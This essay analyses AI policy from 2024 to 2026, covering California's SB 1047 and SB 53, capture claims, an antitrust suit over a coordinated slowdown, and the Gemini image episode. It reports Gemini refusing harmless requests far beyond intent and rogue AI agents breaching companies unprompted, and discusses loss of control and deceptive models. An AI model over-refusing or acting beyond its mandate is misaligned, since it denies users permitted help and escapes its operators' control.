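Critics had spent a year saying that safety rules would benefit OpenAI and Google, but both companies opposed an actual bill when one was proposed. Safety writers took this as evidence against the capture charge.

That conclusion holds for SB 1047. But a company can oppose one rule because it hopes for a more favorable one, and OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead. A bootlegger in Yandle's sense could fight a bill whose details he disliked.

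The federal bills that OpenAI named in its letter suggest what it wanted. One would have given the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would have given researchers better access to computing, and a third would have paid for AI education. None would have kept startups out of the market or restricted OpenAI. By May 2025, Altman was asking the Senate to regulate AI lightly. If he had been waiting for a bill that would better protect OpenAI from competitors, he seems never to have asked for one. It looks more as though OpenAI preferred rules that did not bind it.

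The best remaining argument for capture concerns open-weight models. Under the bill, a developer that published its weights would still have had to take reasonable care that other people's modified versions did not create an unreasonable risk of disaster. That might have persuaded Meta to stop giving away its largest models, which would have helped companies that sell access to closed models and hurt many startups that build on free ones. But OpenAI and Google, which were among the closed companies with the most to gain, opposed the bill.

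### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, and thought rules should depend on how people used a system.

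Governor Newsom objected that the bill ignored small models, while a16z said it would cover too many startups. A law that satisfied Newsom could have covered far more small companies than the bill he vetoed.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which sponsored the bill, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Newsom had begun his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Several of those companies had lobbied against the bill. Outsiders cannot know how much the lobbying affected his decision. If it did affect it, and if the bill would have served the public, the veto itself was a kind of regulatory capture.

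### What policy experts feared

Political scientists have long used "capture" for weak rules as well as for rules that keep competitors out. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues defined it as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. They asked AI policy experts how capture might happen in the United States.

Kevin Wei conducted 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were anonymous and included current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grant-makers. Most were American, with a few from Europe and Britain, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two of his colleagues then sorted the answers independently.

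| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for a law | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technology executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

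Most of the interviewees worried that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were sceptical. One thought AI companies weren't yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors, because their products weren't yet commercially successful. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when the billion-dollar cost of a training run already keeps almost everyone out.

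One former congressional staffer described something close to Andreessen's theory. A large company may want its existing practices written into law, because it then avoids spending more on compliance while its competitors have to catch up.

Most interviewees didn't think that industry had captured American AI policy at the time, which is unsurprising because very little AI policy existed. The sample was small, and Wei found some of the experts through people he knew. He was a fellow at RAND, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy for its work on AI. These limitations don't make the counts wrong, but startup founders might have worried much more about barriers to entry. The study is better evidence of how companies seek influence than of how often they succeed.

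### Andreessen's account of the White House meetings

In December 2024, Andreessen offered much more direct evidence. He told the journalist Bari Weiss on her podcast that he had met Biden administration officials that spring and come away horrified. By his account, they told him not to bother funding AI startups, because AI would be left to two or three large companies that the government would work closely with, control, and protect from competition. He said the meetings helped persuade him to support Donald Trump.

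Former officials disputed Andreessen's account, and nobody has published notes or a recording that would settle the matter. If officials did say what he reported, his "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" was a plan, and no one needed to infer it from the wording of bills.

The administration's published policy doesn't fit well with the story that it had decided to reserve AI for three companies. Biden's executive order didn't limit how many companies could build large models. A government with that plan would probably have restricted open-weight models, but in July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against doing so for the time being and recommended monitoring their risks instead.

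An official may still have said something like it. Toner later admitted that many people in AI safety had long assumed that fewer projects would be safer. An official who shared that assumption might have predicted a market of two or three companies without promising to create one, and Andreessen could have heard the prediction as a threat. His account is a reason to ask what officials privately wanted, but it is weak evidence of what they did.

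### SB 53

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend a better approach. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener amended a new bill, SB 53, to follow their advice. Newsom signed it that September.

SB 53 relies on disclosure and doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. It must follow that framework, publish the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report serious incidents within 15 days.

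| | SB 1047, June 2024 draft | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same, with a $10 million floor for fine-tuning | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that have more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Outside audit | Certificate required before release from 2028 | Required every year from 2026 | Not required |
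| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Required | Not required |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of disaster | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not prohibited, but the developer must publish its assessment |

Wiener added a revenue threshold of $100 million partway through the bill's passage, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained was meant to avoid burdening smaller startups. He later raised it to $500 million. A company with less revenue than that which trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has to publish little more than its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents.

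SB 53 reverses Yandle's clearest sign of a bootlegger's rule, because its strictest duties fall on the companies that earn the most.

The companies still mostly disliked the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists a large coalition of supporters, but Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them. Two technology trade groups opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended. Some of the largest technology companies belong to these groups. The committee lists many concessions to the opponents. The legislature removed independent audits, kept companies' assessments of their internal models confidential, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue.

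If any capture happened here, it was the kind Wei's interviewees feared. Critics can reasonably say that the industry got a weak law, but not that the law protects established companies from startups.

California passed more AI laws in 2026 without reviving the shutdown requirement, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. One of them sets up a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling certain audits. This creates a kind of licence for auditors, not AI developers.

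### Sacks against Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, saying it would have preferred a federal law but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Five weeks later, its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the technology, in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

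David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, replied on X on 14 October. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

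Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He was appealing for good relations more than answering the charge. A week later, in a longer statement quoted by Market Briefs, Dario Amodei promised to keep "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". He also pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, he added, so it had no reason to hurt them.

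The exemption is the best reply because anyone can check it without having to trust Amodei, and it contradicts the claim that this law was damaging startups. A state department can recommend changes to the threshold every year, but only the legislature can make them.

The argument about customers is weaker because a company can value startups that buy its model and still want to stop others from building a competing one.

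Sacks also overstated Anthropic's responsibility. Advocacy groups sponsored both of Wiener's bills, Newsom's experts provided the basis for the second, and Anthropic had asked for a lighter version of the first. Many of the state AI laws that investors complained about covered deepfakes, hiring and other subjects with little connection to frontier safety.

Anthropic did stand to gain, though. It already published a safety framework, and some of its competitors had been slower or vaguer about theirs. Wiener's office said that SB 53 would turn voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field", according to the California State Senate. The former congressional staffer had described nearly the same thing to Wei. But the competitors that had to catch up were companies run by billionaires, such as Meta and xAI. Requiring them to publish safety plans may have helped Anthropic's business,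 but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from founding an AI company.

Money from the leading laboratories went to both sides. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour safety rules, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had helped to fund, planned to spend $125 million that year on candidates who wanted lighter rules. Brockman was therefore funding opposition to the kind of rules that, according to the capture charge, would protect incumbents such as OpenAI.

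### One federal law in place of many

By 2026, much of the argument was about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft that would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal version. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, said state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. Laws about how people use AI would have remained in force.

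Preemption can help small companies, because the fixed costs of complying with 50 different state laws weigh most heavily on them. But preempting a law like SB 53 would help them little, because it already exempts nearly all startups. Most of the savings would go to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

A weak federal law could also be worse than the state laws it replaced. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state AI laws.

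Anthropic took a similar position in June. According to the Miami Herald, it asked Congress not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, and wanted independent safety tests for the most powerful models. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited congressional sources who said that only a Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance of passing before 2027.

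On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not have required model evaluators to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

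Very little in the bill's reported terms would have kept new competitors out. This is the only case here in which an incumbent wrote a whole bill itself, so it is where such barriers would be most expected. A government that has to prove imminent catastrophe in court will rarely stop any company, large or small. The terms look more like an attempt by the company to limit government interference with its own products.

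The secrecy was still bad for Anthropic, which had argued for years that AI companies should be more open. People can reasonably suspect regulatory capture when a company drafts its own regulation in private.

The safety advocates' reaction doesn't fit Andreessen's argument either. The alleged bootlegger wrote a bill, and the Baptists attacked it.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Companies can form a cartel without the help of a law by agreeing among themselves not to compete. In September 2026, four paying AI subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of making such an agreement. They sued in federal court in California on behalf of all such subscribers.

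*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the case rests largely on the events of 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day urging the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs argue that a deal among rivals to progress more slowly than they would under competition is anticompetitive and gives subscribers less for their money. They also cite the July statement in which employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

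An example with invented figures shows why safety advocates and antitrust lawyers can see the same agreement so differently. Two laboratories each have $20 billion in sales. Each can race, spending $10 billion on research, or slow down and spend $4 billion. If only one slows down, it loses $12 billion in sales to the other.

- If both race, each makes $10 billion.
- If one slows down alone, it makes $4 billion and its rival makes $22 billion.
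- If both slow down, each makes $16 billion.

Neither company will slow down alone. Dan Hendrycks told the Brookings panel in 2023 that companies that want to take more care have this problem. An agreement solves it, but like a cartel, it also raises each company's profit by $6 billion and makes customers wait longer for better models, whether the executives act out of fear or greed.

How the companies spent the savings and what happened to their competitors would distinguish a cartel from the agreement Amodei described. If the $6 billion went into safety research and outsiders could check, the agreement would look more like the one he described. A slowdown among four companies also gives a fifth the chance to catch up, so a real cartel would need some way to hold the fifth back.

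Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law. He also wrote that it would help if the American government mediated, or at least enabled, such talks. A waiver would let the leading companies discuss safety and would not stop a startup from competing. But if the companies used those talks to design a limit that the government then imposed on everyone, Andreessen's prediction would be much closer to coming true.

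According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the largest companies controlled safety. Rowley shares the fear that Andreessen mocked and is using it to argue against the companies Andreessen accused of exploiting it.

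To win, the plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. It is suspicious that four executives publicly endorsed an idea on the same day, but American courts usually require more evidence than that. The published essays also weigh against a conspiracy, since conspirators tend to keep their plans secret.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

The laboratories kept proposing to coordinate. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman suggested that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web described the plan that month in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

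OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limit on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the words that actually come next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Better models score lower, so the limit would be a score that nobody could go below without showing adequate safeguards.

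A limit on the most capable models would restrict the leading companies first. Smaller companies could keep improving until they reached the limit, so it would initially help them catch up. Such a limit is therefore very different from a licence that a company needs before it can start.

Once the leading companies have passed a limit, a newcomer has to prove that its safeguards are adequate too, perhaps at great expense. If those companies also decide what counts as adequate, they will be judging their competitors' applications.

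Even the choice of measure could give one company an advantage. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company especially good at reinforcement learning could then keep improving its products while its competitors waited at the limit.

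## The censorship charge in government policy, 2024 to 2026

Andreessen warned of AI censorship in June 2023 but cited no case in which it had gone too far. Google's Gemini image generator became such a case in February 2024.

### Google's pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google let users of its chatbot, Gemini, create pictures of people. By the end of the month, Gemini had produced pictures of Black British kings, Indian Vikings and racially diverse Nazi soldiers. It often refused requests for pictures of white people, sometimes with a warning about harm, but fulfilled requests for people of other races. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

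According to Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024), Gemini added its own interpretation to each image request and sent the result to a separate model, Imagen 2, which drew the picture. One user found that adding "with a sign that says" to the end of a request produced a picture of someone holding a sign that displayed Gemini's additions.

Chatbots make these additions to users' requests to compensate for image models' training pictures, which reflect the biases of the culture that made them, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*. Suppose a chatbot adds a randomly chosen ethnicity to half of all requests for pictures of people. Pictures of someone walking a dog become more varied, as the developer wanted. But up to half the pictures of medieval English kings are wrong, because the chatbot applies the rule regardless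 of which people the user asked for.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for "cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and had begun to refuse harmless requests.

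Zvi Mowshowitz liked the principle in Google's apology that Gemini should give users what they ask for unless it is harmful. But *The Gemini Incident Continues* (Mowshowitz, 2024) called Google's explanation "highly disingenuous". The explanation didn't say how Google had missed behaviour that users found with ordinary requests.

Mowshowitz thought some of Gemini's written answers were worse than the pictures. Gemini would write an argument that rights come from a social contract, but not that they come from God. It would help persuade someone not to have children, but it was very hard to get it to argue for having them. Asked whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm, it replied that there was no definitive answer. Google corrected several of these answers within days, and Mowshowitz warned that some might have been flukes. He would have minded less if Gemini had refused to argue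 either side, which would have been annoying but wouldn't have favoured anyone.

### Bias or loss of control?

From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism* treats the episode as deliberate and finds "smoking guns" in a Google paper on how the company trained the model. Ben Thompson of Stratechery blames cowardice, because he thinks Google was altering the world's information for fear of bad press. An essay in TIME blames poor planning. It argues that Google foresaw the embarrassment of a model biased towards white people but didn't think through how people would use the feature, and suggests that the people who could have thought this through often have little power.

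Others hardly cared about the politics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?* calls the pictures an example of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its instructions but defeats their purpose. Mowshowitz wrote that the main lessons "have nothing to do with the culture war" and concern how people direct and control AI. He recommended a popular thread arguing that if Google hadn't intended the pictures, the problem was much bigger than it looked, because a leading AI company couldn't predict what its own instructions would do.

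The pictures are a weaker example of lost control than that suggests. If Gemini's prompt to Imagen 2 specified a Black king, Imagen 2 followed the prompt. Mowshowitz conceded that anyone could have predicted the result of adding a request for diversity to every prompt regardless of context. The instruction was bad and testing was lacking, and companies made both mistakes long before AI. The refusals are better evidence. Google wanted Gemini to be somewhat cautious, but it was far more cautious than Google intended, in places where caution made no sense. That can happen with any model trained on human ratings.

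For Andreessen's charge, the episode proves that a company can quietly tilt what an AI system shows to a very large number of people. It gives much less support to his account of the cause. He expected government agencies and activist groups to keep widening a framework for restricting speech, but no law required Google to do this, and fear of extinction had nothing to do with it. Ridicule also made Google retreat within weeks of the launch. (Investors were calmer. On Monday 26 February, Google's shares were down only about 1.5% over five days.)

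Some people who worried about losing control of AI objected to the hidden instructions for a different reason. The commentator Janus noticed that Google seemed to be misrepresenting the user's words to Gemini, in a way that Gemini could detect. Mowshowitz thought this would make models more deceptive. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that dangerous AI systems would work out how to deceive people anyway.

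### What safety writers wanted instead

Mowshowitz wanted companies to treat AI more like a search engine, and to "honor the spirit of the first amendment as much as possible". They would give users what they asked for unless it could harm other people, such as help with making a bioweapon, hacking a website or faking a picture of someone. This was close to Andreessen's position in 2023, when he accepted limits on the worst speech.

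Mowshowitz also suggested that, before changing a request for a picture, the chatbot could estimate how often a given kind of person would appear in that setting. He guessed that he and one engineer could build this in a day and have it work about 99% of the time, but thought reaching 99.99% would be incredibly hard. A 1% error rate is fine for pictures of Vikings but would be useless for blocking instructions that could kill thousands of people, so he didn't find it reassuring that Google could fix the pictures easily.

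That week he also worried that people would come to think of all restrictions on AI as "woke" and so oppose even those meant to prevent a catastrophe. He had seen only one person make this mistake so far. He blamed some of the confusion on effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and who, he said, deliberately mixed up the two kinds of restriction. But he admitted that companies and others had been mixing them up for much longer.

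Anthropic's Jack Clark later accepted that developers had contributed to the problem. In his newsletter, Import AI (2025), he wrote that companies had tried to build safety into the base model, which made some models "overly censorious" and "politicized AI safety". He was pleased that companies could now use classifiers, small separate models that check a larger system's inputs or outputs. Google's ShieldGemma 2, for example, screens images for sexual, violent and dangerous content.

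A separate filter makes it easier to block dangerous help while allowing offensive opinions. A company can filter questions about pathogens without restricting the main model's answers about politics. But users can rewrite ShieldGemma 2's instructions to suit their own rules, which would also make it useful to a censor.

### Britain's new name

The British government originally assigned both concerns to its AI Safety Institute. When it set up the institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent.

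On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government promised in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that neither free speech nor "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" was central to the institute's work. Other parts of his department would deal with bias, partly through a competition for ways to make AI fairer.

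Safety researchers had drawn almost exactly this distinction in 2023. Kyle presented it as what the institute had been doing all along, and said its work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed that it had focused on security from the start. They may have been right about how the staff spent their time, but Sunak had promised something broader.

The institute continued to test whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Blocking such images restricts content because of what it shows, so the government distinguished crime from opinion more than it distinguished what a system can do from what it says. Andreessen, who had no objection to restricting child pornography, would probably have accepted that distinction.

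The institute also continued to work on loss of control. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle cited the international safety report led by Yoshua Bengio, which had warned of risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute's first grants under its new name offered researchers up to £200,000 for work that included overseeing and controlling highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

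Most of those who objected were concerned about present-day harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, among those alarmed by the change. The AI Now Institute warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that the UK institute was turning towards defence, where advanced models could create security risks of their own. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety had borrowed two of AI Now's proposals to show how much the two sides had in common, but the British government treated their concerns as separable.

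### The American version

On 3 June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), brought Andreessen's charge into official policy. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

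He gave no example, and the institute was unlikely to provide one. It was part of a standards agency, tested models by agreement with their developers, and couldn't order a company to change what a chatbot said.

Under the same announcement, CAISI was to evaluate models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick had accused his predecessors of using national security as a pretext, but he kept the testing for national security reasons. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published the next day, called Lutnick's language on standards "somewhat contradictory". A month later, Carvao argued that the new name marked a real shift from reducing long-term risks to favouring speed and global competitiveness.

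| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| What officials said about speech | The institute would not focus on it | Earlier policy had been a cover for censorship |
| Testing that continued | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks |
| Loss of control over AI | Kept as a risk to study | Missing from the list of tasks |
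| Other tasks | Fraud, child sexual abuse, models from any country | Hidden flaws in rivals' models, resisting foreign rules that burden American companies |

The two governments therefore kept much of the same testing, but Kyle said that the institute had never been about speech, while Lutnick said that speech had been the hidden purpose.

### The order against "woke AI"

Seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, President Trump signed the order published as the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It was one of three AI orders he signed that day alongside a national plan for AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319*. It applies to the large language models that federal agencies buy:

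1. A model must be "truth-seeking". It should answer factual questions truthfully, respect historical accuracy, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete.
2. It must also be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's example of a dogma to avoid is DEI, short for diversity, equity and inclusion.
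3. Contracts must include these principles. If an agency cancels because a vendor has broken them and not put things right, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model.
4. The White House budget office writes the detailed guidance, which has to allow for technical limits. ETO's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes that the order also permits exceptions for national security systems.

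Pictures from a Gemini feature that Google had withdrawn 17 months earlier were part of the justification for the executive order. In a post reproduced in Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* (2025), the activist Christopher Rufo celebrated that the government would no longer buy AI that defaulted to a "black George Washington".

The budget office published its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. The guidance relies heavily on disclosure. Vendors must provide documents such as their acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles.

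### Is the order itself censorship?

Legal Insurrection expected critics to accuse Trump of censoring AI, and answered that the aim was to give the government factual, unbiased systems. A better defence is that the government is a customer and can refuse a product that gets history wrong, as a school can reject a bad textbook. The order leaves companies free to sell any chatbot to everyone else. It also allows a political slant that users can see, so it would have ruled out Google's hidden additions but not an openly conservative or progressive assistant.

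The defence is weaker if companies don't make a separate model for the government. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year from federal agencies, and a separate version would cost it $60 million a year. It can give up the contracts or make its ordinary chatbot acceptable to the government. Most companies would keep the contracts, and every other customer would then get a chatbot that follows the government's idea of neutrality.

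Somebody also has to decide what "neutral" means. An official who enforces "truth-seeking" has to judge which answers about vaccines, climate or sex are true, the same power over facts that made liability for misinformation a threat to speech. The policy names DEI but no right-wing dogma, so vendors can tell which complaints to worry about. The word "intentionally" does little to limit this discretion. Google intended to show a range of people but did not intend the inaccurate images of Vikings, so an official could have decided the case either way.

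Mowshowitz had run into the same difficulty with Gemini. He thought a chatbot might do better to say that making value judgments was not its role, and to apply that rule to every question. But he pointed out that refusing to answer can also convey a judgment. After Google stopped Gemini from hesitating over Musk and Hitler, Gemini began calling the comparison deeply offensive, and he asked what hesitating over some other comparison would then imply. Under a neutrality rule, officials would have to settle thousands of such cases or, more likely, would leave vendors to guess.

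The order is therefore good evidence for the modest form of Andreessen's argument, that the power to shape what AI says attracts political pressure. A government used its position as a buyer to influence what models say on contested subjects. Companies noticed, and that autumn 404 Media ran a story headlined "Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke".

But Andreessen had expected "coastal elites" to apply the pressure through AI safety, and it came instead from a president he had supported. The order relies on government purchasing contracts, which would exist even if nobody had ever worried about extinction, rather than on any test for bioweapons or rule about frontier models. Its only real link to alignment research is that a company trying to comply would probably use RLHF, which alignment researchers helped create.

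### Britain in November 2026

By late 2026 the British institute was discussing loss of control more openly than it had in 2025. Its directors said in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They also thought that AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months.

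Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four principles he wanted the G20 countries to agree on in 2027. The first three are that people should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should check developers' work. Those three don't limit anyone's opinions, but the fourth, that the public should be confident AI is "a force for good, not harm", is vague enough to cover speech.

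The AI Security Institute also studies how AI systems persuade people, a subject close to politics. It ran large experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive and published them in *Science*. Measuring persuasion doesn't restrict it, though a future government could use the results to argue for restrictions.

It is hard to establish whether safety researchers persuaded British ministers. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that Kyle's announcement was very similar in tone to the new American administration's statements about AI, and a minister who only wanted to please Washington would also have dropped bias and freedom of speech. But he would have had less reason to tell Parliament that models themselves might become dangerous, as Kyle did within two weeks. This is fairly good evidence that officials distinguished that danger from concerns about bias and freedom of speech. The word "security"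 probably made the distinction easier to act on.

The institute is in no position to censor models because it still depends on companies to share them voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

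### Washington in November 2026

In the United States, the language of security explains more of the policy. CAISI's 2025 list of dangers kept those that defence and intelligence officials already understood. It left out the danger that an AI system might act against its operators' wishes, which is what most distinguishes alignment research from ordinary security work.

That danger returned to government policy as a cybersecurity problem. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that this came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. When an agent breaks into a business nobody told it to attack, that is a failure of control as well as a security breach. An alignment researcher would want to know why the agent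 did it, but a test of hacking ability mainly shows whether it could do it again.

The American centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a reference to the kind of system alignment researchers have worried about for decades. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called the centre tiny and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

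CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released its testing framework. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes results on "institutional faith".

Secrecy matters more here because the same administration also polices the ideology of the models it buys. Outsiders who can't see the tests or the results can't tell whether officials objected to a model's hacking ability or to its opinions. Officials may never have confused the two, and publishing the framework would let people check.
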